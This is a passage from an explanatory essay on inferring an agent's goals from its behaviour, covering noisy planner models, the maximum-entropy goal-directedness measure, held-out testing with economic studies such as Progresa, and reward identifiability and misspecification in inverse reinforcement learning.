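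The choice between hard and soft values depends on what the forecaster thinks causes the noise. Soft values make sense if odd choices reflect reasons the observer can't see. Hard values make more sense if those choices are slips, because the agent gains nothing from having more chances to slip. The two kinds of value converge as beta grows, but at ordinary levels of noise, a beta fitted with one kind shouldn't be used to forecast with the other.

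### Choosing among planners

The simplest noisy planner is *epsilon-greedy*. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) defines it as an agent that takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. With two actions and an ε of 0.2, it takes the better one 90 percent of the time, whether the two are worth 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.61 and 0.60. A Boltzmann agent chooses almost evenly when the values are close and strongly favors the better action when they are far apart. Epsilon-greedy therefore suits an agent whose errors don't depend on how much reward they lose, such as a robot with a faulty switch.

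*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a set of axioms that only the Boltzmann policy satisfies. The central axiom is that an agent's relative preference between two actions shouldn't depend on what other actions are available. Epsilon-greedy violates this. If the agent in the corridor can also stand still, the odds of the best action against the other original action rise from 9:1 to 13:1 under epsilon-greedy but stay the same under the Boltzmann policy.

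But the axiom is reasonable only if the actions are really distinct. Suppose the corridor has two identical doors on the left, both leading to the water. A Boltzmann forecast that counts them as separate actions raises the probability of going left from 0.65 to 0.78, though few people would expect a second door to make the agent want water more. The forecaster therefore has to decide what counts as one action before computing the probabilities.

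Both planners also ignore how hard the best action is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, make this objection to the Boltzmann model, in which an action's probability depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to discover. Arghal and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this objection in their maze-walking language model, whose share of optimal moves fell as they added obstacles, even after they controlled for the distance to the goal.

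Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the agent searches ahead until it runs out of budget, and they infer the budget along with the reward. They tested this on simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. In states held out of training, the budget model predicted 44 percent of the next moves correctly and a Boltzmann model predicted 20 percent. The test favored the budget model, because the researchers had generated the moves with the same kind of limited search. But it still shows that adjusting beta can't make up for the wrong account of an agent's mistakes.

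The advantage was much smaller with real people. The budget model correctly predicted 44.2 percent of human chess moves. Another model, which used the same kind of search but fitted the balance between exploring moves and exploiting what it had found, reached 43.8 percent, and a network trained to imitate human moves reached 42.1 percent. The inferred budgets were at least sensible, since they rose with the players' ratings and the time allowed per move.

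Other planners are more elaborate. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), for example, uses one that forms plans and revises them as the agent acts. A forecaster can compare several planners on the training data, but all the usual ones are much simpler than people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a wrong planner can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

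### Mixing policies trained on the reward

Shimi proposes training policies on the attributed reward from many starting conditions and mixing them, instead of using a formula for noise. The predicted probability of an action in a state is the share of the policies that take that action in that state.

The mixing is necessary because a trained policy may always take the same action in a given state, which gives every other action a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one unexpected move in a thousand makes the average log score minus infinity, even if the policy predicted the other 999 perfectly. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics, where the best policy is generally deterministic but people in the same observed state make different choices.

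Suppose 100 learners train on the water-and-food reward, and 40 of them find the food early and never discover that the water is better. The mixture predicts a step left with probability 0.6. That number reflects habits that learners pick up while seeking a reward, which neither hard nor soft values can represent. The mixture should help most when the target system was itself trained and the forecaster knows roughly how it learned, unlike a mouse, for which there is no comparable learner to train.

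The method takes a lot of compute, since every candidate reward needs its own hundred training runs. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of zeros, because an action none of the hundred policies takes still gets zero probability. The forecaster has to reserve a little probability for such actions, and should use training data to choose how much.

A less obvious drawback of mixing the policies state by state is that the forecast doesn't use earlier runs to narrow down which policy the system has. Suppose the target system always goes right, and the forecaster watches ten runs. If the forecast treats each run as a fresh draw with a 0.4 chance of going right, the probability of all ten going right is 0.4 to the power of 10, or about one in ten thousand. If the forecast instead assumes that the system has one of the hundred policies and keeps it, the probability is 0.4, because the first run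 rules out the policies that go left.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) builds a forecast of this second kind. In its example, a commuter with three routes to work takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. A Boltzmann model with a known reward still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats each day's deviation as an independent random error. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign a probability to each whole policy, in proportion to e raised to beta times the policy's expected total reward, and update these probabilities as the person acts. The method is close to what Shimi had in mind, except that the weights come from this formula instead of from the results of training many separate learners.

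One test of the distribution over policies used recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Although the reward was known, neither a policy trained to play optimally nor a Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions better than chance, so even the right reward can give a useless forecast if the planner is wrong. The distribution over policies adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes and predicted almost as well as a network trained on recordings of other human games.

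### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use a noisy planner to measure how goal-directed a system is toward a given utility function (their term for the reward). They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) and base it on Dennett's intentional stance.

A system can pursue a goal well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues don't assume any particular level of skill. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a set of policies ranging from the worst possible performance, through purely random behavior, to the best. In a Markov decision process, where the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, each is a Boltzmann policy computed from soft values. The policies differ only in beta, which can be negative.

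MEG is the predictive advantage of the best policy in this set over random guessing:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))]

The sum is over the decisions in a run, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the system's own behavior. The score has a single peak as beta varies. At the peak, the model policy's average utility equals the system's.

The mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time has an average utility of 0.6 if the utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without it. The model policy goes toward the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β is log 2. MEG is therefore 0.19, the margin by which this forecast beat random guessing in the earlier calculation. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an infinite β and a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

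Because the definition searches over beta, multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change MEG. If the utility doubles, the best beta halves and MEG stays at 0.19. With a fixed beta, the score depends on the scale of the utility. At a beta of 1, the forecast for a mouse that always takes the cheese scores −0.13, and doubling the utility improves this to −0.018, although neither the mouse nor its goal has changed.

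The constant beta can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets a MEG of 0.69 for the cheese utility. This is acceptable for a measure of how unlikely the behavior is to be accidental, and MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version for those who object. But someone testing the claim that the mouse wants the cheese has to restrict beta to positive values.

If nobody knows the goal, MEG can also search over a class of utility functions. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class includes functions that simply reward whatever actions the policy takes, so a high score is informative only if the class excludes such functions.

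MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a windy grid world with a cliff. When they made a policy act at random more often, its MEG fell toward zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy each time. MEG for the true utility fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But MEG stayed high when they searched over utility functions, because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true one did.

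*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can count as fully goal-directed even if the tower it builds is too short. The result is a ratio of performances, so unlike MEG, it doesn't give probabilities for particular actions.

MEG can never be negative, because it fits beta (and, in the broader version, the utility function) to behavior already observed, and a beta of zero always matches random guessing. To turn it into a held-out test, the investigator has to choose the utility function and a positive beta on training runs, keep both fixed, and average the same difference of logarithms over new runs.

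Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in eight of ten training runs and six of ten held-out runs. The training runs give a beta of log 2 and a forecast of 0.8. On the held-out runs, this forecast scores −0.78, which is 0.08 worse than random guessing. Recomputing MEG from the held-out runs would give +0.02, because that would lower beta to fit them.

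## Choosing which behavior to hold out

In a simple example, twelve squares form a ring, numbered like the hours on a clock. A piece of cheese lies on square 4, and a mouse starts each run on square 12. The cheese is four steps away clockwise and eight counterclockwise. In the training runs, nine out of ten of the mouse's steps are clockwise.

More runs of the same kind would be a weak test of whether the mouse wants the cheese, because almost any forecast would do well on them, including one that doesn't mention a goal. The figures below are three forecasts of the probability of a clockwise step. The first comes from a lookup table, which gives the share of the mouse's steps from each square in training that were clockwise, or 0.5 for a square with no record. The other two each attribute a goal to the mouse and, for simplicity, give a probability of 0.9 to a step along the quicker route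 to that goal.

| Held-out behavior | Lookup table | Goal: reach square 4 | Goal: eat the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps from the recorded runs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole new runs from square 12 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New starting state: square 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New layout: the cheese is on square 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed transitions: glue on the short route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
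| Intervention: the mouse is already full of cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

### What each kind of holdout demands

Randomly chosen time steps are the easiest to predict. The investigator removes some steps from the recorded runs, fits the forecasts to the rest, and predicts the missing ones. The lookup table does as well as either goal, and copying the previous step would do about as well, because a mouse moving clockwise usually keeps going that way. Passing this test shows only that the forecast describes what the mouse does in these conditions.

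Holding out whole trajectories prevents copying from neighboring steps, but the lookup table still has an entry for nearly every square the mouse visits. Passing this test adds evidence that the pattern carries over from one run to the next. An attribution that fitted well only because of one odd run, such as one in which a noise frightened the mouse, would do worse.

New starting states help distinguish goals from habits. From square 8, the cheese is closer counterclockwise. The lookup table has no record of that square, and a mouse with a habit of going clockwise would take the long way around. If the mouse turns counterclockwise, a goal explains its behavior better than the lookup table or the habit does. But the starting state has to be one the mouse has never passed through. A mouse that always sets out from one end of a corridor passes through every square on its way to the cheese,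 so a lookup table already covers a start from the middle.

A new layout can separate the two goals. With the cheese on square 10, a mouse that wants to reach square 4 would still go clockwise. A mouse following the lookup table would too, because the table is based on squares. A mouse following a table based on smell would still reach the cheese, since "step toward the stronger smell" works wherever the cheese is. To rule out the smell table, the investigator could add a barrier that forces the mouse to walk away from the smell first.

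After a change in transitions or prices, the actions have different results or costs, though everything may look and smell the same. Suppose the investigator puts glue on the short route, so that only one clockwise step in three succeeds. The short route now takes twelve attempts on average, and the long one still takes eight. A table that bases its predictions on sight and smell alone still predicts clockwise. A pass therefore shows that the mouse takes the consequences of its actions into account, and some rewards lead to different predictions only after a change like this. But the mouse has to know about the glue. If it doesn't, it will go clockwise whichever goal it has, and if it gets fifty runs to find out, it may just form a new habit. The most informative runs come soon after it discovers the glue.

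In a deliberate intervention, the investigator picks a change because the rival forecasts differ on its effect, and decides at random which runs will get it. For example, the investigator could toss a coin before each run and, on heads, let the mouse eat its fill of cheese first. A full mouse that wanted only cheese would have no reason to prefer either direction, while under the other two forecasts its behavior would not change. The coin toss makes it unlikely that a difference between the two sets of runs comes from something else, such as the time of day. A lookup table could predict the result only if someone had already recorded runs with a full mouse.

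This ranking is rough. The glue requires more planning than moving the cheese does, but it doesn't separate the two goals, so an investigator comparing a goal with a particular rival should look for situations where their forecasts differ. The harder tests also depend on more assumptions about beliefs and planning. Passing one is therefore stronger evidence for the goal, but it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from the goal or from one of those assumptions.

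It also matters whether the held-out situation is new to the agent. A maze left out of the data used to fit the forecast may resemble thousands in a language model's own training data. Correctly predicting the model's moves in that maze still counts in the forecast's favor, but it doesn't show that the model worked out its route from a goal instead of following a habit.

### Economic models under a changed policy

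Economists infer preferences mainly to predict behavior under changed policies, so they have run tests near the top of this ranking. Their results also apply to IRL. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that a standard economic method is equivalent to a popular form of IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Keane and Wolpin (2005), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, trace such tests back to the economist Daniel McFadden. Before the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system opened, McFadden estimated how people chose among ways of traveling and forecast how many would take the train. He later compared the forecast with actual use.

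A randomized experiment in Mexico allowed a cleaner test. In 1997 the government began Progresa, a program that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. It randomly assigned 320 villages to the program and 186 to a control group. The payments, which started in the fall of 1998, came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model of parents' preferences using only families who weren't receiving the subsidy. Each year, the parents in the model decide whether to have another child and whether each existing child will go to school, work or stay at home. Schooling had no direct cost whose effect Todd and Wolpin could measure, but a child in school gives up a wage, and wages varied with the distance to a city. Parents who kept a child in school despite a good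 wage therefore showed something about how they valued schooling against income. Todd and Wolpin used the fitted preferences to predict what the subsidized families would do.

For children aged 12 to 15, predicted and actual attendance under the subsidy differed by less than one percentage point, at about 75 percent for girls and 77 percent for boys. Predicting the subsidy's effect is a harder test, because attendance was already high without it. For girls in the subsidized villages, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys, it predicted an effect of similar size, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. A forecast of no change for boys might have been just as accurate. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points for children who had finished sixth grade but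 were behind in school.

Experiments like this are rare, so Keane and Wolpin used non-experimental data instead. They fitted models to young women's choices in five American states and predicted choices in Texas, where welfare was much less generous. A mother with one child and no other income received $377 a month on average in Texas, compared with $654 in Michigan. They chose such a different state because a forecast is less likely to succeed by luck when conditions differ more.

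One of their models attributes lifetime goals to the women, who choose every six months among as many as 36 combinations of school, work, marriage, pregnancy and welfare. The others are statistical formulas that relate a woman's choices to her circumstances and past choices, without working out a plan for her. All the models fitted the five original states about equally well. In Texas, one formula predicted that most white women would be on welfare, so its typical error in the share on welfare was 0.815, on a scale from 0 to 1. That formula's extra terms for the details of the benefit rules had passed a significance test in the original states.

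The most accurate forecasts for Texas came from formulas with a separate constant for each state. But when Keane and Wolpin used one of these formulas to predict the effect of giving the other five states Texas's lower benefits, it implied that the change would greatly increase welfare use and births and reduce work. The planning model's forecasts for Texas were slightly less accurate, but its predictions about the benefit change were more believable. Among Hispanic women in their early twenties, for example, it predicted that welfare use would fall from 15.3 to 10.2 percent and employment would rise by 3 percentage points.

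The winning formulas had an unfair advantage. They had no constant for Texas, so Keane and Wolpin estimated one from the Texas data, which gave the formulas information about how Texans behaved on average. The case for the planning model is also weaker than it looks, since it rests on what seems plausible and nobody observed the five states adopting Texas's benefits.

### The generalization criterion

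Psychologists have a version of this test called the generalization criterion, which Jerome Busemeyer and Yi-Min Wang (2000) contrast with cross-validation in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. Both methods start by estimating a model's parameters from one experiment. Cross-validation then scores the model on a new sample from the same experimental design, while the generalization criterion scores it on a new design without re-estimating the parameters. For the mouse in the ring, the generalization criterion would mean estimating beta with the cheese on 4 and using the same beta to predict what happens with the cheese on 10.

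The difference between cross-validation and testing on a new design matters most when data are plentiful. Given enough records, a lookup table predicts new samples from the same design about as well as anything can, so cross-validation won't penalize it. A new design requires every model to extrapolate. It also allows a fair comparison of simple and complicated models, because their parameters are already fixed.

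Keeping the parameters fixed can be too strict, though. The search budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred for chess players rose with the time allowed per move. A budget fitted to fast games would predict slow games badly, even if the players wanted the same thing in both. The investigator could instead fit a rule for how the budget depends on time, then test that rule on a time limit left out of the training data.

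### Keeping the held-out data separate

Steps in the same run resemble each other, so each run should go entirely into either the training set or the held-out set. If runs on the same day also resemble each other, all of that day's runs should stay together. Resemblance within runs also makes the held-out set less informative than its size suggests. If the set contains ten runs of fifty steps, and the scores of any two steps in the same run have a correlation of 0.2, the usual formula for clustered data divides the number of steps by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2, which is 10.8. The 500 steps then give about as precise an estimate of the average score as 46 independent steps would.

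Each individual's behavior should be recorded separately. To test what one mouse wants, the investigator should infer a reward from some of that mouse's runs and use it to predict the rest. To test whether a goal is common to mice, the investigator should hold out mice that are not in the training data. Pooling all the mice's runs and splitting them at random tests neither claim properly. Two copies of the same AI model can count as one individual, but a model before and after further training should count as two.

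The Texas constant shows why the forecast has to be fixed in advance. Although it was a single exception and was openly reported, it makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Choosing a planner, or deciding how many goals to attribute, requires a separate set of behavior. Suppose an investigator tries twenty equally good planners, and each one's average score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the twenty scores will typically be almost 0.04 too high. The investigator should therefore fit every version on one set, choose among them on a second, and score only the chosen version on a third.

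Published studies don't always do this. Todd and Wolpin (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe an experiment by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan in 120 schools in rural India. Half the schools monitored teachers' attendance with cameras and paid them according to how many days they attended. The researchers fitted a model of teachers' choices to data from those schools, then used the other half both to choose among versions of the model and to validate it, so the chosen versions probably look a little more accurate than they are.

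### Why pooling can produce a goal that nobody has

When there is little data on each individual, fitting one reward to all of them can predict each one poorly. Suppose five mice choose water over cheese 90 percent of the time, and five others choose cheese over water 90 percent of the time. Their combined choices split evenly, so the pooled reward assigns cheese and water the same value, although every mouse prefers one to the other. Its forecast scores −0.69 per choice, whereas forecasts fitted to each mouse would score −0.33.

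The pooled reward correctly predicts the group's even split under the old conditions, but it can fail to predict even the group's behavior when conditions change. Suppose all the mice follow a Boltzmann policy with a beta of 1, and the investigator makes the water harder to reach, which lowers its value by 1 for every mouse. The pooled reward predicts that the share of choices going to water will fall to 27 percent. The actual share is 40 percent, the average of 77 percent for the water-lovers and 4 percent for the cheese-lovers.

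One compromise is to assume that individuals fall into a few types. In their study of Progresa, Todd and Wolpin fitted three types of household. The largest, 56 percent of the sample, valued schooling most and treated boys and girls much alike. The other two valued schooling less, with 36 percent of the sample seeming to favor boys and 8 percent seeming to favor girls. A forecaster can start with these proportions and use each household's training data to update the probability that it belongs to each type.

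Even a single household's behavior may combine the choices of several people. In their 2020 survey, Todd and Wolpin describe a study by Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio of how Progresa affected spending on food in Mexican cities. A standard model that treats the household as one decision maker predicted that families would spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they got richer, but the share went up. Angelucci and Attanasio suspected that this happened because the program gave the money to women and couples bargain over how to spend it. When they looked only at households headed by single women, their estimates stayed stable after the program began.

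### The case for using all the data

Holding out data leaves the investigator fewer observations from which to infer the reward. In Bayesian theory this is a mistake, because the best forecast uses every observation. Bayesians instead judge a model by the probability of the data under it, averaged over its prior, which protects against overfitting by automatically penalizing needless flexibility.

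Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, accept this argument but point out that it assumes people don't revise their models after seeing the data. They imagine a policymaker who has tested a school subsidy at one level and hires two modelers to predict the effect of a higher one. If the modelers see all the data and are paid according to how well their models fit, each has an incentive to adjust the model to the data and report the result as if it had been planned from the start. In the example, they do this by dropping the assumption that lets their models add anything to a simple comparison of families with and without the subsidy.

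If the policymaker instead withholds some data and pays each modeler according to their model's log score on it, modelers can expect to earn the most by reporting their honest beliefs. Once the policymaker has chosen a model, its modeler can refit it to all the data, including the withheld observations.

Schorfheide and Wolpin simulated this with 1,000 observations, half of them with the subsidy. The policymaker did best by withholding half the data and showing the modelers only one of the two groups, much as Todd and Wolpin had done in Mexico. Withholding less made the models hard to tell apart, and withholding more made the modelers' estimates too imprecise. Even with the best split, the policymaker picked the model favored by a full Bayesian analysis only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If the subsidy had a very large effect, this rose to nearly 100 percent,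 compared with about 85 percent at best when the modelers saw a mixture of both groups.

The exact numbers depend on a very simple simulation, and when researchers hold out their own data, readers have only their word that they didn't look at it. A researcher who did fix the reward, the planner and the priors in advance has less to gain from a holdout. But the simulation also assumes that one of the two models is true. Keane and Wolpin say theirs is literally false, as any simple model of a person or an animal is likely to be. A false model can fit one set of conditions well and still extrapolate badly, so there is good reason to test it under new conditions even if the modeler is honest.

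Withholding a whole condition can remove the only evidence about part of the reward. In their survey, Todd and Wolpin give the example of people who feel ashamed to accept welfare. Data from a place without a welfare program can't show how strong that feeling is, so a forecast based on that data will predict too many claims, even if it is right about how people value income and leisure. The investigator could instead train on the people who were offered welfare and hold out those who weren't.

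## When different goals make the same predictions

An agent stands at a junction with water two steps away down the left corridor and four steps away down the right. A run ends when the agent reaches the water. One investigator attributes to the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the water. With a discount factor of 0.9, a left turn is then worth 0.9 and a right turn 0.729. Another investigator attributes a reward that doesn't depend on the water: 0 for turning left and −0.171 for turning right. Under both rewards the left turn is better by 0.171, so a Boltzmann policy with a beta of 10 turns left 85 percent of the time either way. Recording more of the agent's turns would therefore give the investigators no reason to prefer one reward to the other.

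A wall across the entrance to the left corridor would make the two rewards predict different behavior. Pushing at the wall brings the agent no closer to the water, so the water reward predicts a right turn. Under the turn reward, the agent still loses nothing by pushing left and still loses 0.171 by going right, so that reward predicts that the agent will stand there pushing at the wall.

Different goals can predict the same behavior. Economists call this the identification problem, and Rawat and Rust list it among the difficulties that economics and machine learning still share. A new experiment can often distinguish between possible rewards. Assumptions about how the agent plans are harder to distinguish, because some make the same predictions in every possible experiment.

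### Equivalent rewards

The turn reward comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Φ can assign any number to each state, as long as it assigns 0 where a run ends. Over a run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, so shaping never changes which action is better or by how much. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the equivalence still holds with new walls, slippery floors or new starting points.

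With the wall in place, the two investigators' rewards still made different predictions, because the turn reward leaves out part of the shaping. Suppose Φ is the value of each square: 0.9 at the junction, 1 on the first square to the left and 0.81 on the first square to the right. A step left then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, or 0, and a step right earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or −0.171. These rewards depend on the square where the agent ends up. Each push at the wall leaves the agent at the junction and earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9, or −0.09. Pushing forever would earn −0.9 in total, so the fully shaped reward also predicts a right turn. The turn reward instead assigns 0 and −0.171 to the left and right turns themselves, which made no difference until the wall changed where a left turn leads.

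In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate use the term *S′-redistribution* for a change in how much reward an action earns for each possible next state that keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose a lever delivers water on half of all presses. A reward of 1 for the water predicts the same behavior as a reward of 0.5 for each press. If someone disconnects the lever from the water, the water reward predicts that the agent will stop pressing once it notices, while the press reward predicts that it will continue. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens, such as turning left and staying put, because that outcome adds nothing to the average.

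Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Observing the agent from a new starting state therefore can't distinguish two such rewards, although it can distinguish a goal from a habit. Changing the environment's transitions can distinguish them if the combination includes redistribution. Under any of the standard planners, a reward inferred in one environment may therefore have the wrong best policy in another, even if the planner is correct and the data are unlimited.

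Shaping depends on the discount factor, so changing the agent's discount factor can also make the original and shaped rewards predict different behavior. In the earlier corridor, food worth 0.6 is one step to the right and water worth 1 is two steps to the left. If Φ is again the value of each square at a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped reward is 0 for every step toward the water and −0.3 for the step to the food. An agent with this shaped reward would step left at any discount factor, but an agent with the original reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would prefer the food.

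Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long the run lasts. With a bonus of 1 per step, the value at the junction would be 10 for an agent that never drank and 2.8, including the reward for the water, for one that walked straight to the water. An investigator who added the bonus would therefore predict that the agent avoids the water.

### What an experimenter can identify

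Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much of this ambiguity an investigator can remove by choosing the agent's environments. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state where it arrives. The second assumption excludes shaping terms that vary between states, because those also depend on the state the agent leaves.

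"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" separates two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's reward. The first, *representational unidentifiability*, is a matter of units. In the paper's setting runs never end, so multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant changes no behavior in any environment. The paper argues that this ambiguity is superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. The remaining ambiguity is called *experimental unidentifiability*, because the right experiment can remove it.

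In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It would take this path if only x were rewarding, or if a square y on the way were also rewarding, but less so. A maze with different walls shows that the agent does value y. Another maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four steps away, which gives the investigator an idea of how much the agent values each.

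An experimenter who can set the transitions at will can find the whole reward with a simple procedure. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates. The same method finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty are enough.

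None of these experiments can rule out a constant reward, because it fits any behavior. Amin and Singh set this case aside. It does little harm in a prediction test, because a Boltzmann planner with a constant reward gives every action equal probability, so any forecast better than chance scores higher.

The more serious limitation is that the procedure needs an agent that makes no mistakes and understands each new environment. With a real mouse, the experimenter would have to infer the mouse's errors and beliefs from the same choices used to infer its goal.

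### The rational agent and its mirror image

A mouse that likes cheese and plans well will go to the cheese. So will a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the action it should like least. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. They treat a planner p as a function that turns a reward R into a policy p(R), and define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Giving the reversed planner the reversed reward cancels both minus signs:

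−p(−R) = p(R)

The two mice therefore act alike in every maze, from every starting state and after every intervention, so no held-out test can distinguish them. With a Boltzmann policy, the reversal means changing the signs of both beta and the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an indifferent planner, which produces the mouse's actual policy whatever reward it receives, so it fits the behavior even with a reward of zero. A greedy planner, which looks only at immediate reward, fits the behavior if the reward is 1 for whatever the mouse does and 0 for everything else. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

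These constructions assume that the investigator already knows the mouse's whole policy. An investigator who has seen only thirty runs can build an indifferent planner only from those runs, and that planner cannot predict what the mouse will do in a new maze. Testing on held-out behavior therefore helps rule out planners that merely copy the record, but it cannot rule out the mirror image, which predicts behavior in the new maze exactly as well as the original does.

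Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out these alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The mirror image is about as short as the original, because it adds only two minus signs. The indifferent planner doesn't need a huge table of mazes and moves. It can run the shortest program for the mouse's behavior, which may itself work out routes to the cheese, and ignore the reward it receives.

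They argue that for people the sensible explanation is longer than these degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner for those people would have to include that difference. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. But designing it would require already knowing which explanation is sensible.

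Another reply is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because behavior alone can't establish it. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Dennett's intentional stance includes this assumption, and anyone who restricts beta to positive values makes it too.

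Evidence other than behavior might also help, but less than one would hope. Natural selection can't favor a mouse that likes cheese over one that hates cheese but perversely seeks it, because both eat the same cheese. An investigator can read a program's code and see whether it picks the highest or the lowest number. But engineers often write controllers that minimize a penalty, and nobody thinks that such a controller perversely seeks what it hates. The difference in that case is only notation. People can say what they want, but speech is behavior too, and a listener has to assume that the speaker doesn't mean the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments about their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

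The choice between the two readings doesn't affect forecasts, so someone testing whether a mouse acts as if it pursued the cheese can adopt the rational reading as a convention. The choice matters more to someone who wants to give the mouse what it likes, because the two readings imply opposite actions.

### When the planner is slightly wrong

Even if we set aside the mirror image, the assumed planner will be wrong in some respects. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. In practice, it matters whether a small error in the planner causes only a small error in the inferred reward. If it doesn't, Skalse writes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, researchers should probably give up on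 IRL as a way to learn human preferences.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless under each standard assumption about the agent's planner, given unlimited data from one environment. An investigator who assumes a Boltzmann policy will still infer a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, the investigator can be wrong only about beta. The same limit on ranking applies to the soft-value version. If the investigator assumes perfect optimality, that assumption must be exactly right.

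An investigator can correctly infer an agent's best policies and still mispredict its behavior. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent takes the better of two actions 90 percent of the time, although one is worth 0.61 and the other 0.60. An investigator who assumes a Boltzmann policy with a beta of 1 correctly infers which action is better, but estimates the difference in value as ln 9, or about 2.2. If the better reward then moves one step farther away, its value drops to 0.55 and the agent switches to the other action, but the investigator predicts that it won't switch because the estimated difference is so large.

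None of the standard planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. If the agent in the corridor with food and water has a discount factor of 0.9 and a beta of 2, it steps left 65 percent of the time. An investigator who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 can match this by raising the reward for water from 1 to 1.8, since 0.5 × 1.8 is also 0.9. If the water then moves to four steps away, the agent still goes left 56 percent of the time, but the investigator predicts 32 percent. Watching the agent's later steps might expose the mistake, because the investigator allows only food and water to be rewarding. If any action in any state could carry a reward, some reward function would fit every step perfectly even with the wrong discount factor.

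This result is about exact agreement. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measured the size of the errors and found that even a slight mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They had earlier presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly the right policies. Knowing enough about the reward in advance can remove this sensitivity. For example, if only one transition is ever rewarding, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

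Machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe on the AI Alignment Forum how such mistakes arise. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an investigator who assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they like walking. If the investigator wrongly thinks a person could have taken some action, the person's failure to take it looks like a strong dislike of that action.

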